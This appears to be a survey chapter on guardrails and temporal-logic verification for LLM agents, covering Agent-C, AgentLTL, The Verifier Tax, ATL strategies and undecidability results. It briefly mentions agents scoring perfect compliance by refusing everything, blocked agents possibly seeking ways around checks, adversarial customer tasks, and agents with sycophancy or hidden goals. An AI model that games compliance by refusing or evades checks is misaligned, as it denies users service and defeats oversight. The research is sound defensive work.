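Suppose the agent has assessed a claim and now proposes *pay*. The trace fixes $tool_0$ as *assess* and $tool_1$ as *pay*. The rule requires an authentication before position 1, but the only earlier position contains the assessment. Later steps can't change this, so Z3 finds a contradiction and Agent-C blocks the payment. If the model then proposes *authenticate*, Agent-C allows it, and it also allows the payment once the tool has returned the right customer.

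The query leaves the rest of the trace open, so Agent-C blocks a call only if no continuation could then satisfy the rules. An undecided request doesn't block anything until the agent tries to finish. Agent-C then checks whether the trace can end there and, if not, ends the run with an error status. The proof that whole runs comply covers only runs that end without this status, so Agent-C can detect a failure of R2 but can't produce the missing decision.

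How Agent-C replaces a bad call depends on the model. With open-weight models, it can delete the output back to the start of the tool name and continue from there, with a penalty against repeating the same call. Companies that host closed models don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C must request a completely new call. On retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, regenerating from the tool name completed 42% of tasks, compared with 37% for requesting a new call, and generated about 40% less text. If the model runs out of attempts, it receives an error message with possible reasons.

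The guarantee also assumes that nothing else changes the data between the check and the call. If two agents handle the same order, for instance, one could change the payment method just after Agent-C has checked it for the other.

### Results on customer-service tasks

The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They added 34 adversarial tasks in which a simulated customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different payment account. Conformance is the share of tasks without a violation. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes without a violation.

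With Agent-C, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. These averages include the adversarial tasks. On ordinary retail tasks, both models already had conformance above 90% without Agent-C. In the conference version, utility rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Another version of the abstract has higher utility figures, but only the conference figures match the paper's detailed results.

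Agent-C should achieve perfect conformance by design, because it doesn't execute calls that break its rules. The rise in utility is more informative, though it may partly come from how utility is defined. If blocking a violation turns a corrupt success into a clean one, utility rises even though the agent completes no additional tasks.

The study also compared Agent-C with two other guardrails, AgentSpec and DynaGuard. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule requires the user's confirmation before a money transfer if the recipient is not a family member. Rules can also stop the agent, have the language model re-examine its action, or carry out a prescribed action instead. In the paper's own tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay. DynaGuard is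 a language model that reads the policy in English and judges each call.

These are the results for an agent based on Qwen3-32B. The first three columns cover retail tasks, and the times also include airline tasks:

| Guardrail | Conformance, ordinary tasks | Utility | Harm, adversarial tasks | Time per ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 38% | 26% | 14% | 333 s |
| DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 20% | 494 s |
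| AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 2% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 0% | 480 s |

Agent-C increased the time per task by 44%, but this includes the time spent generating replacement calls, so the solver alone added less. The comparison with AgentSpec depends on rules that Agent-C's developers wrote for AgentSpec, whose own developers might have written better ones. With this model, AgentSpec also had slightly higher utility on the airline tasks, at 39% against Agent-C's 36%.

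Blocking can also help an agent complete more tasks, even when the measure ignores violations. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested short programs that check a call's arguments and the database before the call executes. These checks improved safety, and they also raised task success because some blocked calls would have silently changed the database in ways that made the task impossible to complete.

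### Scoring partial compliance

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use one set of rules to block calls, score finished traces and train models. Their rules can refer to every value of some kind in a trace, for example to require that the agent eventually close every file it opens. Each rule $\kappa_i$ has a weight $w_i$. If $V$ is the set of rules that a trace violates, its compliance score is

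$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in V} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the shop weights R1 at 5, R2 at 3 and R3 at 2. The refund without authentication breaks only R1 and scores $1 - 5/10 = 0.5$. With equal weights it would score 0.67. The score therefore depends on how serious the shop considers each violation, and a high average score can still include refunds to impostors.

The researchers compared two ways of blocking. Block-and-warn refuses a violating call and explains the problem, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. It therefore can't guarantee R1, although the models rarely repeated a blocked call. Soft-block refuses repeated calls too, and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

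The tests used artificial tools with names like "tool_a" that performed simple arithmetic. Tasks needed between 2 and 50 calls in a prescribed pattern of steps, branches and loops. The average compliance scores were:

| Model | No blocking | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
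| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn helped five of the seven models. The other two had the highest scores without blocking. Soft-block gave three models their lowest score (four, according to the paper's text), because a model can't correct a mistake after the run has ended.

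Most failures involved the order of calls. Without blocking, every model did worst on checks of the overall call sequence, passing between 11% and 69% of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15% of these checks but got 94% of the final answers right. Some of these failures may be harmless, since the rules come from a single reference trace for each task and may require an order that doesn't matter.

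### Training on the score

A compliance score can also be used as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scores well. Because the score gives partial credit, a model can learn from a trace that breaks only some of the rules. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 300 simplified tasks. The model attempted each task 16 times, and training favoured the attempts with the highest rewards. Half the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the correct answer and a quarter from similarity to a reference trace.

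| Test | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full benchmark | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13% | 57% |
| patterns left out of training | 0.628 | 0.803 | 8% | 46% |

On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The untrained model often called tools repeatedly without making progress. The gains on new patterns suggest that the model learned something general about following procedures, but it still failed every task that combined nested loops with branches. All three parts of the reward improved together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the compliance score.

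The other parts of the reward matter because an agent could get a perfect score on R1 to R3 by rejecting every request. Elkoussy and Perez saw a similar effect in a separate experiment without training. They checked whether every name and number in an answer had appeared in a tool's output. When they told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence, more answers passed, but for the larger models most of the additional passes were refusals, which pass vacuously.

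Training also can't replace blocking, because it only makes violations less likely. But a trained agent that rarely proposes a forbidden call would spend less time on retries.

### When blocking doesn't lead to a clean success

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, got a much less favourable result on the same τ-bench tasks with two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In their Triad-Safety system, one copy of the model plans, another proposes a call and a third checks it against the policy. If the checker rejects a call, the agent gets the reason and can try again.

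The checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation. The checks also made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, which is the "tax" in the title.

Blocking did not cause the low rate of clean successes. Without a checker, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.2% of retail tasks, none of them cleanly. With the checker, it completed 21.5%, including 0.6% of all tasks that it completed cleanly.

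The checker must also have missed most of the violations in the successful runs. After three rejected attempts the software executed the last proposal anyway, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a checker, too few to account for those violations. Most of the violations in retail concerned the data in the calls rather than their order. Sah and colleagues therefore recommend a program that checks where that data came from.

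They also emphasise that agents seldom succeeded after a rejection, with rates of about 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks and lower rates in retail. But these agents seldom succeeded even without a rejection. Across both models and both kinds of task, the success rate was 21.3% for runs without any rejection or tool error, 18.7% for runs with only rejections, and 7.7% for runs with both rejections and tool errors.

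Several differences could explain why Agent-C did so much better:

| | Agent-C | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3 (8B to 32B), Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4-9B |
| Checker | solver with formal rules and access to the database | another copy of the agent's model |
| After a block | the software obtains another call | the agent gets the reason and tries again |
| When attempts run out | the call doesn't execute | the last proposal executes |
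| Simulated customer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-7B |

Model size alone does not explain this, since Agent-C's smallest agent, Qwen3-8B, completed 42% of retail tasks without a violation and is smaller than both models that Sah and colleagues used. They acknowledge that larger models might still recover better from a rejection.

The limit on conversation length also explains little. GPT-OSS-20B had at most 15 turns per task and GLM-4-9B had 30. In separate retail tests, raising GPT-OSS-20B's limit from 15 to 30 increased its success rate only from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it further to 80 made no difference. Clean successes stayed near zero at every limit. GLM-4-9B needed the extra turns to complete airline tasks, but few of these successes were clean.

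The two studies also counted violations differently. The audit in *The Verifier Tax* covered invented data in general, whereas Agent-C's rules cover specific conditions, such as whether the authenticated customer owns the order. Some runs counted as violation-free successes under Agent-C's rules might therefore fail that broader audit. The exact checker and how it obtains a replacement call probably explain much of the remaining difference, but nobody has tested these factors separately.

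*Toward Safe LLM Agents* interprets the verifier tax as evidence that a blocked agent looks for a way around the check. It rates the certainty of the finding as very low because no independent group has replicated it. However, in the runs that reached the retry limit, the checker gave the same reason for all three rejections, which suggests that these agents were repeating a mistake rather than finding a way around the rule.

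### Stopping halfway through a transaction

Blocking a call can cause harm if the agent has already done part of a task. Suppose a refund takes two calls, one that transfers the money and one that marks the order as refunded. If a rule blocks the second call, the customer has the money but the order doesn't show the refund, so another agent may issue it again. Ending the run, as soft-block does after repeated violations, can leave the same inconsistency.

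Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge this risk, although it could not arise with the arithmetic tools they used. They suggest deciding case by case whether to block, warn, undo earlier steps or call a human. For the refund, the shop could combine both steps in a single tool and check all the rules before the transfer. If the bank can't take part in a joint transaction, the tool could first mark the order as "payment in progress" so that no other agent starts a second transfer. A person would then resolve any order that stayed in that state.

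Checking all the rules together also helps when rules conflict, as the survey and opt-out rules did. Because Agent-C's query covers every rule, it would block a payment before any money moved if the customer had opted out. But the solver tests only whether a compliant continuation is logically possible, so it can't account for the bank's server failing after the first call.

Another option is to verify the agent's whole plan before its first call. *Soteria* (2026) combines this verification with a monitor that checks each call during the run. If the plan satisfies every rule and the agent follows it, no call should break a rule partway through the run. The monitor is still necessary because the verifier may run out of attempts before proving every rule, or the agent may depart from the plan. In either case, the shop still needs a way to finish or undo a refund that stops partway.

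## Several agents with their own goals

A proof of R1 covers every choice in the workflow model, whoever makes it. For other rules it matters who makes which choice. Suppose a customer wants 640 euros back and both checks are complete. R5 forbids paying directly, so the case continues like this:

| State | Who chooses | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| checked | agent | reject the claim, or ask the manager |
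| asked | manager | approve, or decline and return the case to "checked" |
| approved | agent | pay |

R2 requires a payment or a rejection. It fails on a run where the agent keeps asking and the manager keeps declining, even though the agent could satisfy it at any time by rejecting the claim. A payment occurs on some run, but the agent can't bring it about alone. Knowing whether an outcome occurs on every run or on some run is therefore not enough to determine what each party can achieve.

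### What a coalition can ensure

A strategy is a rule, such as "ask the manager once, and reject the claim if the manager declines", that gives an agent's next action for every possible history. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) presents ATL, a logic for making statements about strategies. Its models are games in which every agent picks a move in each state, and the combination of moves determines the next state. In the refund game, only one party has a choice at a time.

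ATL replaces CTL's path quantifiers with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a set of agents called a coalition. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ holds in a state if the members of A have strategies that make ψ true on every resulting run, whatever the other agents do. An empty coalition gives CTL's "on all paths" quantifier, and a coalition of all agents gives its "on some path" quantifier.

| Formula | Value at "checked" | Reason |
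|---|---|---|
| EF paid | true | the manager may approve |
| ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ F paid | false | the manager can decline every request |
| ⟨⟨manager⟩⟩ F paid | false | the agent can reject the claim |
| ⟨⟨agent, manager⟩⟩ F paid | true | together they can ask, approve and pay |
| AF (paid ∨ rejected) | false | they may go back and forth forever |
| ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ F (paid ∨ rejected) | true | the agent can reject the claim |

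So payment is possible, but the agent can't ensure it. The agent can, however, ensure a decision.

Software computes these values with the same backward search as for CTL, but also considers whose turn it is. For ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ F paid, it starts from the paid state and labels "approved", because the agent can pay from there. The manager moves in "asked", so that state gets a label only if all the manager's moves lead to labelled states. Declining does not lead to one, so the search stops. If the manager belongs to the coalition, one move to a labelled state is enough, and the labels spread to "asked" and then to "checked".

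ATL can also express a stronger version of R4, in which the manager can always get a case closed without help from the agent or the customer:

$$\langle\!\langle\emptyset\rangle\!\rangle\,\mathsf{G}\;\langle\!\langle manager\rangle\!\rangle\,\mathsf{F}\,closed$$

Alur and colleagues give a similar example from computer hardware. Engineers had used CTL to specify that a processor can always eventually read and write a memory cell. That formula is true even if the processor succeeds only when all the others cooperate, a condition the paper calls "collaborative possibility". The ATL version is true only if the processor can get access whatever the other processors do.

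ATL allows only one temporal operator directly after each coalition. The full R2, G(receive → F(pay ∨ reject)), has an F inside a G, so expressing "the agent can ensure R2" requires ATL\*, a larger logic that allows any LTL formula after a coalition. Checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the size of the game multiplied by the length of the formula. For ATL\*, the time is doubly exponential in the worst case, which means it grows like $2^{2^n}$, which is about 4 billion for $n = 5$ and 18 quintillion for $n = 6$.

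### Winning and doing one's best

De Giacomo and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to business processes in *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*. In their model, each agent $i$ controls a set $X_i$ of atomic propositions that describe its choices, and an "environment" controls the rest. The environment must follow the process specification whatever the agents choose. A strategy for each agent and one for the environment together determine exactly one trace, called the play.

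A strategy $\sigma_i$ is winning for the goal $G_i$ if the play satisfies $G_i$ for all strategies $\sigma_{-i}$ that the other agents might use and all strategies $\sigma_e$ of the environment:

$$\forall \sigma_{-i}\ \forall \sigma_e:\quad play(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}, \sigma_e) \models G_i$$

If no winning strategy exists, the agent can still use a best-effort strategy, which is one that no other strategy strictly dominates. One strategy strictly dominates another if it achieves the goal in every situation where the other does, and in at least one where the other fails.

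In the refund game, the agent has no winning strategy for the goal "F paid". Its only best-effort strategy is to keep asking for as long as the manager declines. Rejecting the claim immediately is not best effort, because it never achieves the goal, while asking does with some managers. Asking once and then rejecting is not best effort, because some managers approve the second request. If the manager always declines, the customer never gets a decision, so a best-effort agent for this goal can violate R2.

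The goal "F (paid ∨ rejected)" avoids this problem but creates another. Rejecting every claim immediately is a winning strategy, and so is asking once and rejecting only after a refusal. Dominance ranks the two strategies equally, although customers would prefer the second. A goal in this theory is either achieved or not, and De Giacomo and colleagues leave costs and incentives to later work.

Best-effort strategies always exist, and if a winning strategy exists, every best-effort strategy is winning. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin proved in *Best-Effort Synthesis* that finding a best-effort strategy has the same worst-case complexity as looking for a winning one. Their method classifies a history as "winning" if the agent can still guarantee the goal, "pending" if it can succeed only with the environment's cooperation, and "losing" if it can't succeed. A best-effort strategy never needlessly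 turns a winning history into a pending one, or a pending history into a losing one.

### Three ways to run the travel-expense process

In the travel-expense process, three agents make choices:

| Agent | Choices | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| traveller | mark the claim as customer-facing or internal | the claim is eventually approved |
| expense handler | find the documents sufficient, find them clearly insufficient, or ask for a new submission | well-documented claims that reach the handler are eventually approved, and the others are eventually denied or resubmitted |
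| manager | approve or deny | the claim is eventually approved or denied |

The handler receives customer-facing claims and the manager receives internal ones. The environment determines whether the documents are good. De Giacomo and colleagues left the manager's goal open because they trust the manager to use informal knowledge.

Under central control, one controller chooses all three strategies so that all three goals hold. In the paper's solution, the traveller marks well-documented claims as customer-facing and all others as internal. The handler approves the well-documented claims, and the manager approves everything. This meets the goals, but badly documented claims bypass the only person who checks documents. The formulas also don't refer to whether a trip really was customer-facing. A company that wants honest marks and proper documents has to write both into the goals or the process.

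When the agents decide for themselves, each needs some idea of what the others will do, which the company can state explicitly. Suppose the traveller assumes that the handler approves good documents and sends back poor ones, while the manager denies every claim. According to the paper, the traveller can then guarantee approval, but only by always choosing the customer-facing route. The printed specification doesn't quite support this guarantee, because it allows every new submission to be as poor as the last, so a claim could go back and forth forever. Always choosing that route is therefore only a best-effort strategy, unless the specification also assumes that the documents are eventually good, in which case the guarantee holds.

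The company can also leave the assumptions implicit, so that each agent expects the others to pursue their own goals as well as they can. Software then starts with all strategies, removes those that others strictly dominate, and repeats this until nothing changes. The result is unique and gives every agent as much freedom as possible. For winning strategies, there may be no solution or several, since more freedom for one agent can mean less for another. How to choose fairly among several solutions remains an open question.

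In the travel process, a traveller with good documents still chooses the handler. The paper concludes that a traveller with poor documents chooses the manager, because the handler would rather deny a weak claim than ask for a new submission. But either action satisfies the handler's formula, so a traveller who expects to be asked for a new submission could reasonably choose the handler. The paper's conclusion therefore depends on a preference that isn't part of the handler's stated goal.

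### Four problems

De Giacomo and colleagues study four computational problems for such processes:

- Realizability: does a winning strategy exist? The traveller has none without assumptions, because the handler and the manager might both deny the claim. All three agents together have one.
- Synthesis: compute a winning strategy, or a best-effort one if none wins.
- Model checking: if every agent stays within its allowed strategies, does every possible trace satisfy some further formula?
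- Guardrailing: does the history so far still fit at least one of an agent's allowed strategies?

The allowed strategies are the winning or best-effort ones for the agent's goal and assumptions. There are usually infinitely many of them, so software can't list them. It works instead with the set of traces that they can produce. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025), in *LTL Synthesis under Multi-Agent Environment Assumptions*, showed how to do this for an agent that assumes each of its peers will achieve a known goal. Let $\Theta$ be the strategies that the agent expects from its peers and $CNS(\Theta)$ the traces consistent with them. A strategy achieves the goal $G$ under this assumption exactly when it enforces

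$$CNS(\Theta) \to G$$

without any assumption. An automaton can recognise the traces in $CNS(\Theta)$, so the usual methods for building strategies from automata apply.

*Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about how an agent decides, so the agent may be a machine-learning system and nobody needs to look inside it. The method also allows nested assumptions, such as one about what the handler expects of the traveller. Two agents may hold contradictory assumptions about a third.

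### Finding who broke the rule

A trace-level monitor reports that a rule has failed, but not who is at fault. Suppose a company requires that every well-documented claim eventually be approved. A traveller with good documents marks the claim as internal, although the company has told travellers that the manager denies all internal claims. The manager then denies it:

| Latest event | Rule on the trace | Traveller's allowed strategies | Manager's allowed strategies |
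|---|---|---|---|
| traveller submits good documents | currently violated | some fit | some fit |
| traveller marks the claim as internal | currently violated | none fit | some fit |
| manager denies the claim | currently violated | none fit | some fit |
| case ends | violated | none fit | some fit |

The breach is the first move after which none of an agent's allowed strategies fits the history. Here, that move is the traveller's mark. The traveller could have guaranteed approval by choosing the handler, so every allowed strategy for the traveller does that. The manager's denial is not a breach, because the manager's goal allows either decision. Someone who reads only the trace might still blame the manager, since the denial came just before the case ended. The guardrail identifies the traveller's breach before the manager has seen the claim.

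This verdict depends on the stated assumptions. If the company had told travellers that the manager approves everything, marking the claim as internal would have been allowed. The manager could still have denied it, so the rule would have failed without any agent committing a breach. Model checking can find this gap before anyone submits a claim, because it checks the rule against every combination of allowed strategies.

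Like a monitor for R2, a guardrail can't report a breach by a manager who simply never answers, unless the company sets a deadline.

A breach in this sense is a departure from assigned strategies, but responsibility can also be understood in other ways. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) bases responsibility on how the outcome would have changed if an agent had acted differently. Its example is a collision between two vehicles that brake with the same probability. If only one of them could have avoided the collision entirely, it seems reasonable to hold that one more responsible, even though both behaved alike. In the travel case, this approach could assign some responsibility to the manager, who could have approved the claim.

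### What the computation costs

De Giacomo and colleagues proved these worst-case costs for goals and processes written in LTL:

| Problem | Cost in the process, goals and assumptions | Cost in the checked property |
|---|---|---|
| realizability and synthesis | doubly exponential time | – |
| model checking | doubly exponential time | polynomial space |
| building a guardrail | doubly exponential time | polynomial space |
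| running a finished guardrail | linear in the length of the history | – |

Polynomial space means that the memory required grows moderately, though the running time may still grow exponentially. Turning the process and the goals into a game takes the most computation. Once the company has built the monitor, following a case takes one pass over its events. The company has to rebuild the monitor when the process or a goal changes, but not for each new claim.

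All the doubly exponential bounds are tight, so no algorithm can do better in the worst case. But the bounds don't show how long the computation would take for a process with seven events and three agents, and the paper reports no implementation. It notes that LTLf synthesis has the same worst-case complexity, yet has tools that perform well in practice. Somebody would still have to build and test such tools for processes with several agents.

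### Goals that an LLM agent may not follow

In the theory, each agent's goal must be written as a formula, but an LLM agent usually gets a prompt such as "resolve the customer's problem and follow the policy". Training may also have given it other tendencies, such as agreeing with whoever writes to it. Agents from other organisations may have undisclosed goals. Calvanese and colleagues describe a procurement process in which a buyer agent collects quotes from supplier agents, some human and some AI-based. The suppliers can have aims beyond those of the process.

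*Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis* partly allows for this. It notes that an agent's biases may lead it to pursue a goal related to its task instead of the task itself. Whoever deploys the agent should therefore specify what it might do, which can be broader than its instructions. But this requires knowing the biases. If the specification is too narrow, the guardrail can still report that the agent has left its allowed strategies, but model checking no longer guarantees anything about the whole process.

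Implicit assumptions depend even more on how agents behave, because they require each agent to avoid dominated strategies. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested something close to this in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, using an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding the item's true value is never worse than any other bid, because a higher bid risks paying more than the item is worth and a lower one risks losing it to somebody who values it less.

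The bidder who should win valued the item at 90. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B bid its true value in one trial and between 75 and 100 in the other 29. The right bidder won every time with both models, so checking only the outcome would not have revealed the difference. Both models are small and old, and newer ones may bid better. Still, a company that relies on implicit assumptions should test them again whenever it changes the model behind an agent.

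### Agents that see only part of the case

De Giacomo and colleagues also assume perfect information, meaning every agent sees the entire history, including the other agents' choices. LLM agents often see much less. In the earlier stolen-account example, an identity agent revoked a confirmation, but the payment agent paid before the message arrived. A guardrail built for perfect information could flag the payment agent for ignoring a revocation it had no way of knowing about.

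Partial information also reduces what agents can ensure. Suppose an agent must pay genuine customers and reject impostors but has no tool for checking identity. With perfect information, it would have a winning strategy. Without the tool, genuine customers and impostors produce the same visible history. A strategy must give the same action for histories that look the same to the agent, so any strategy is wrong for one of the two groups.

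For teams of agents that have imperfect information and remember everything they have seen, the problem becomes undecidable. No program can correctly determine, for every finite game and every ATL formula, whether the formula holds. Alur and colleagues stated this result in 2002, based on an unpublished proof by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea published a full proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

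They start from Turing machines, simple models of a computer that read and write symbols on a tape of cells. No program can decide for every such machine whether it ever halts. Dima and Ţiplea translate each machine into a finite game with three agents:

1. Agents 1 and 2 form a team, and each can see only whether one particular proposition is true. Agent 3 sees everything and chooses between branches of the game.
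2. The branches, laid side by side, represent the cells of the tape, with an extra branch between neighbouring cells.
3. Agent 1 can't distinguish the branch for a cell from the extra branch beside it, so it must make the same move in both. Agent 2 can't distinguish that extra branch from the branch for the next cell.
4. These forced matches carry information from one cell to the next, as the machine does when it moves along the tape. Any move that doesn't match the machine's next step leads to an error state.

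The team can avoid the error state forever if and only if the machine never halts. A program that could check ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok for all these games would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The result rules out a general method, but many particular processes can still be checked. If every coalition in the formula has only one member, the problem is decidable in exponential time for Alur and colleagues' turn-based games. It is also decidable if agents base each move only on what they currently see, because a finite game has finitely many such strategies and software can try them all. An LLM agent without notes or other storage remembers only what fits in its context window, so its memory is finite too, but there are far too many possible contexts to search.

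Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) proved in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that checking teams with full memory is decidable if their information forms a hierarchy, in which each agent sees everything that the agent below it sees. Checking can still take an enormous amount of time. For the related problem of building strategies for a team with a shared goal, no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the time, even with a hierarchy.

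The shop would have such a hierarchy if its payment agent could read everything the identity agent reads. The shop has no hierarchy if only the identity agent sees passport scans and only the payment agent sees bank details. Giving one agent access to the other's records would create the hierarchy, but that agent would then have both the passport scans and the bank details.

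## Rules about amounts, people and deadlines

R5 is the shop's only rule that still has no formula. It requires every payment above 500 euros to be approved beforehand by someone other than the assessor. The threshold is easy to express, because software can set a proposition *large* whenever a payment exceeds that amount. It is harder to express the requirement that the approver and the assessor be different people.

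### Why a fixed list of propositions fails

A shop with three employees could use propositions such as "Ann assesses" and "Ben approves" and list every allowed pair. Each new employee or agent account would need new propositions and a longer formula. A fixed list can't cover everyone if the number of people is unlimited.

To see why, suppose a formula uses $k$ propositions, each describing a single event. An event then has at most $2^k$ different labels. If more than $2^k$ people could approve a claim, two of them must get the same label when they do. Call them Ann and Ben. The formula can't distinguish these traces:

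- ⟨receive, authenticate, assess by Ann, approve by Ann, pay €640⟩
- ⟨receive, authenticate, assess by Ann, approve by Ben, pay €640⟩

R5 forbids the first and allows the second, so the formula misclassifies one of them. With ten propositions, 1,025 possible approvers are enough to cause this error. The same argument applies to rules that compare two amounts, such as "never pay more than the manager approved".

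The program that labels events could compare the two people and set the proposition *approved by someone else* when they differ. That works, but the rule is then part of the program, which somebody has to check.

### R5 and separation of duties

First-order temporal logic replaces propositions with predicates that take arguments. For example, $approve(c,p)$ means "person $p$ approves case $c$ now". It also adds the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"). With O for "once", R5 becomes

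$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall c\,\forall m\,\Big(pay(c,m)\wedge m>500\ \to\ \exists p\,\big(\mathsf{O}\,approve(c,p)\wedge\neg\,\mathsf{O}\,assess(c,p)\big)\Big)$$

Whenever the shop pays an amount $m$ above 500 euros in case $c$, some person $p$ must have approved that case without having assessed it. In case 102 from the morning's log, the LLM agent assessed a claim for 640 euros and the manager approved it. Paying now would satisfy this rule, with the manager as $p$. If the LLM agent had approved its own assessment instead, paying would break the rule because there would be no such $p$.

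R5 is an example of separation of duties, the principle that nobody should be able to complete a sensitive transaction alone. Fraud then takes two people, and a second person has a chance to notice an honest mistake. R5 still lets the manager assess some claims and approve others. A stricter version forbids anyone to do both kinds of work, even in different cases:

$$\forall p\ \neg\big(\mathsf{F}\,\exists c\;assess(c,p)\ \wedge\ \mathsf{F}\,\exists c\;approve(c,p)\big)$$

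A small shop may not have enough staff for that.

Both formulas compare recorded identities, so R5 holds even if an LLM agent assesses a claim under one account and approves it under another. The same model then makes both decisions and may make the same mistake in each. The shop can prevent this by adding $human(p)$ to the conditions on the approver.

### Checking one trace

R5 is easy to check on a finished trace, because the quantifiers only have to cover values that occur in it. Elkoussy and Perez's AgentLTL collects the relevant values from the trace, substitutes each one into the formula and checks each resulting formula separately. If case 102 ends with a payment, its trace contains one case number, one payment and three actors (the customer, the LLM agent and the manager), so ∃p takes at most three substitutions. Nested quantifiers multiply the number of substitutions, so two quantifiers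 over 1,000 values each take a million.

The software can check R5 by considering only the people who appear in the trace, since nobody else can have approved anything. This would be wrong for the rule "every member of the fraud team must approve refunds above 10,000 euros", because a member who never responded doesn't appear in the trace. For that rule, the software has to get the team's names from the staff database.

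Monitoring an open case is harder if the monitor must also report whether a violation is permanent. Felli, Montali and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces*, proved that no algorithm can always compute the four monitoring statuses when rules compare values from different steps. One of their examples is an auction rule for detecting bids at least 20% above the previous one, a possible sign that somebody is driving up the price for the seller.

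The proof uses a monitor for the rule "ψ holds from the next event on", where ψ is any formula. After one event, the status is "currently violated" if some trace satisfies ψ and "permanently violated" if none does. A monitor that always gave the correct status would therefore decide whether ψ is satisfiable, which is undecidable for formulas that compare numbers at neighbouring steps. If each comparison stays within one step, the statuses are computable. Either way, software can evaluate a rule on the trace so far, which is all it needs to block a large payment that lacks approval.

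### Why checking every run can be impossible

Before deployment, a checker has to cover amounts and people that nobody has entered yet. The refund graph had eight markings, but attaching an amount to each case gives it infinitely many states. For some workflows, this makes a complete check impossible in principle.

The usual proof uses two-counter machines. Such a machine has a finite list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers of any size. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that these machines can compute anything a Turing machine can, so the halting problem is undecidable for them too. A workflow with two number fields, $x$ and $y$, can imitate any such machine. Here $x'$ is the value of $x$ after the activity:

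| Instruction for counter x | Activities in the workflow |
|---|---|
| add 1, then go to instruction j | one activity that sets x′ = x + 1 and leads to step j |
| if x is 0, go to j; otherwise subtract 1 and go to k | one activity that requires x = 0 and leads to j, and one that requires x > 0, sets x′ = x − 1 and leads to k |

The activities for $y$ are the same. The workflow can reach the step *halt* exactly when the machine halts, so a program that could check G ¬*halt* for every workflow would solve the halting problem. An ordinary customer account with store credit and bonus points has the two variables this construction needs, because the shop can increase each balance, reduce it and compare it with zero.

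A workflow's data can also make verification undecidable, even without arithmetic. Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues (2012), in *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services*, studied processes that read and update a relational database and receive new values from outside. They proved that verification is undecidable even for rules of the form G p, where p is a plain proposition, so simplifying the rule doesn't help.

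A search can still find violations. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces* (Geatti, Gianola and Gigante, 2022) replaces the propositions of LTLf with statements about numbers or database entries. Its tool, BLACK, looks for a satisfying trace of one step, then two, and so on, using a solver for the arithmetic. If the formula describes a workflow run that breaks the rule, any satisfying trace is a counterexample. With enough time and memory, BLACK will find one if it exists, but otherwise it may search forever. For example, G(x > 3) ∧ F(x < 2) is contradictory, but BLACK never stops searching because it can always postpone F(x < 2) to a later step. Long counterexamples also take time to find. For a variable that starts at 0 and grows by 1 at each step, BLACK needed almost five minutes to find the trace that reaches 2,590.

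### What a designer can give up

The refund process needs much less than two counters. If each case record stores the amount, the assessor and the approver, R5 for a single case becomes

$$\mathsf{G}\big(pay \wedge amount>500\ \to\ approver\neq none \wedge approver\neq assessor\big)$$

This version has no temporal operator inside a quantifier, as the logic of Geatti and colleagues requires. It assumes one assessor per case. If several people can assess the same claim, the record needs a field for each.

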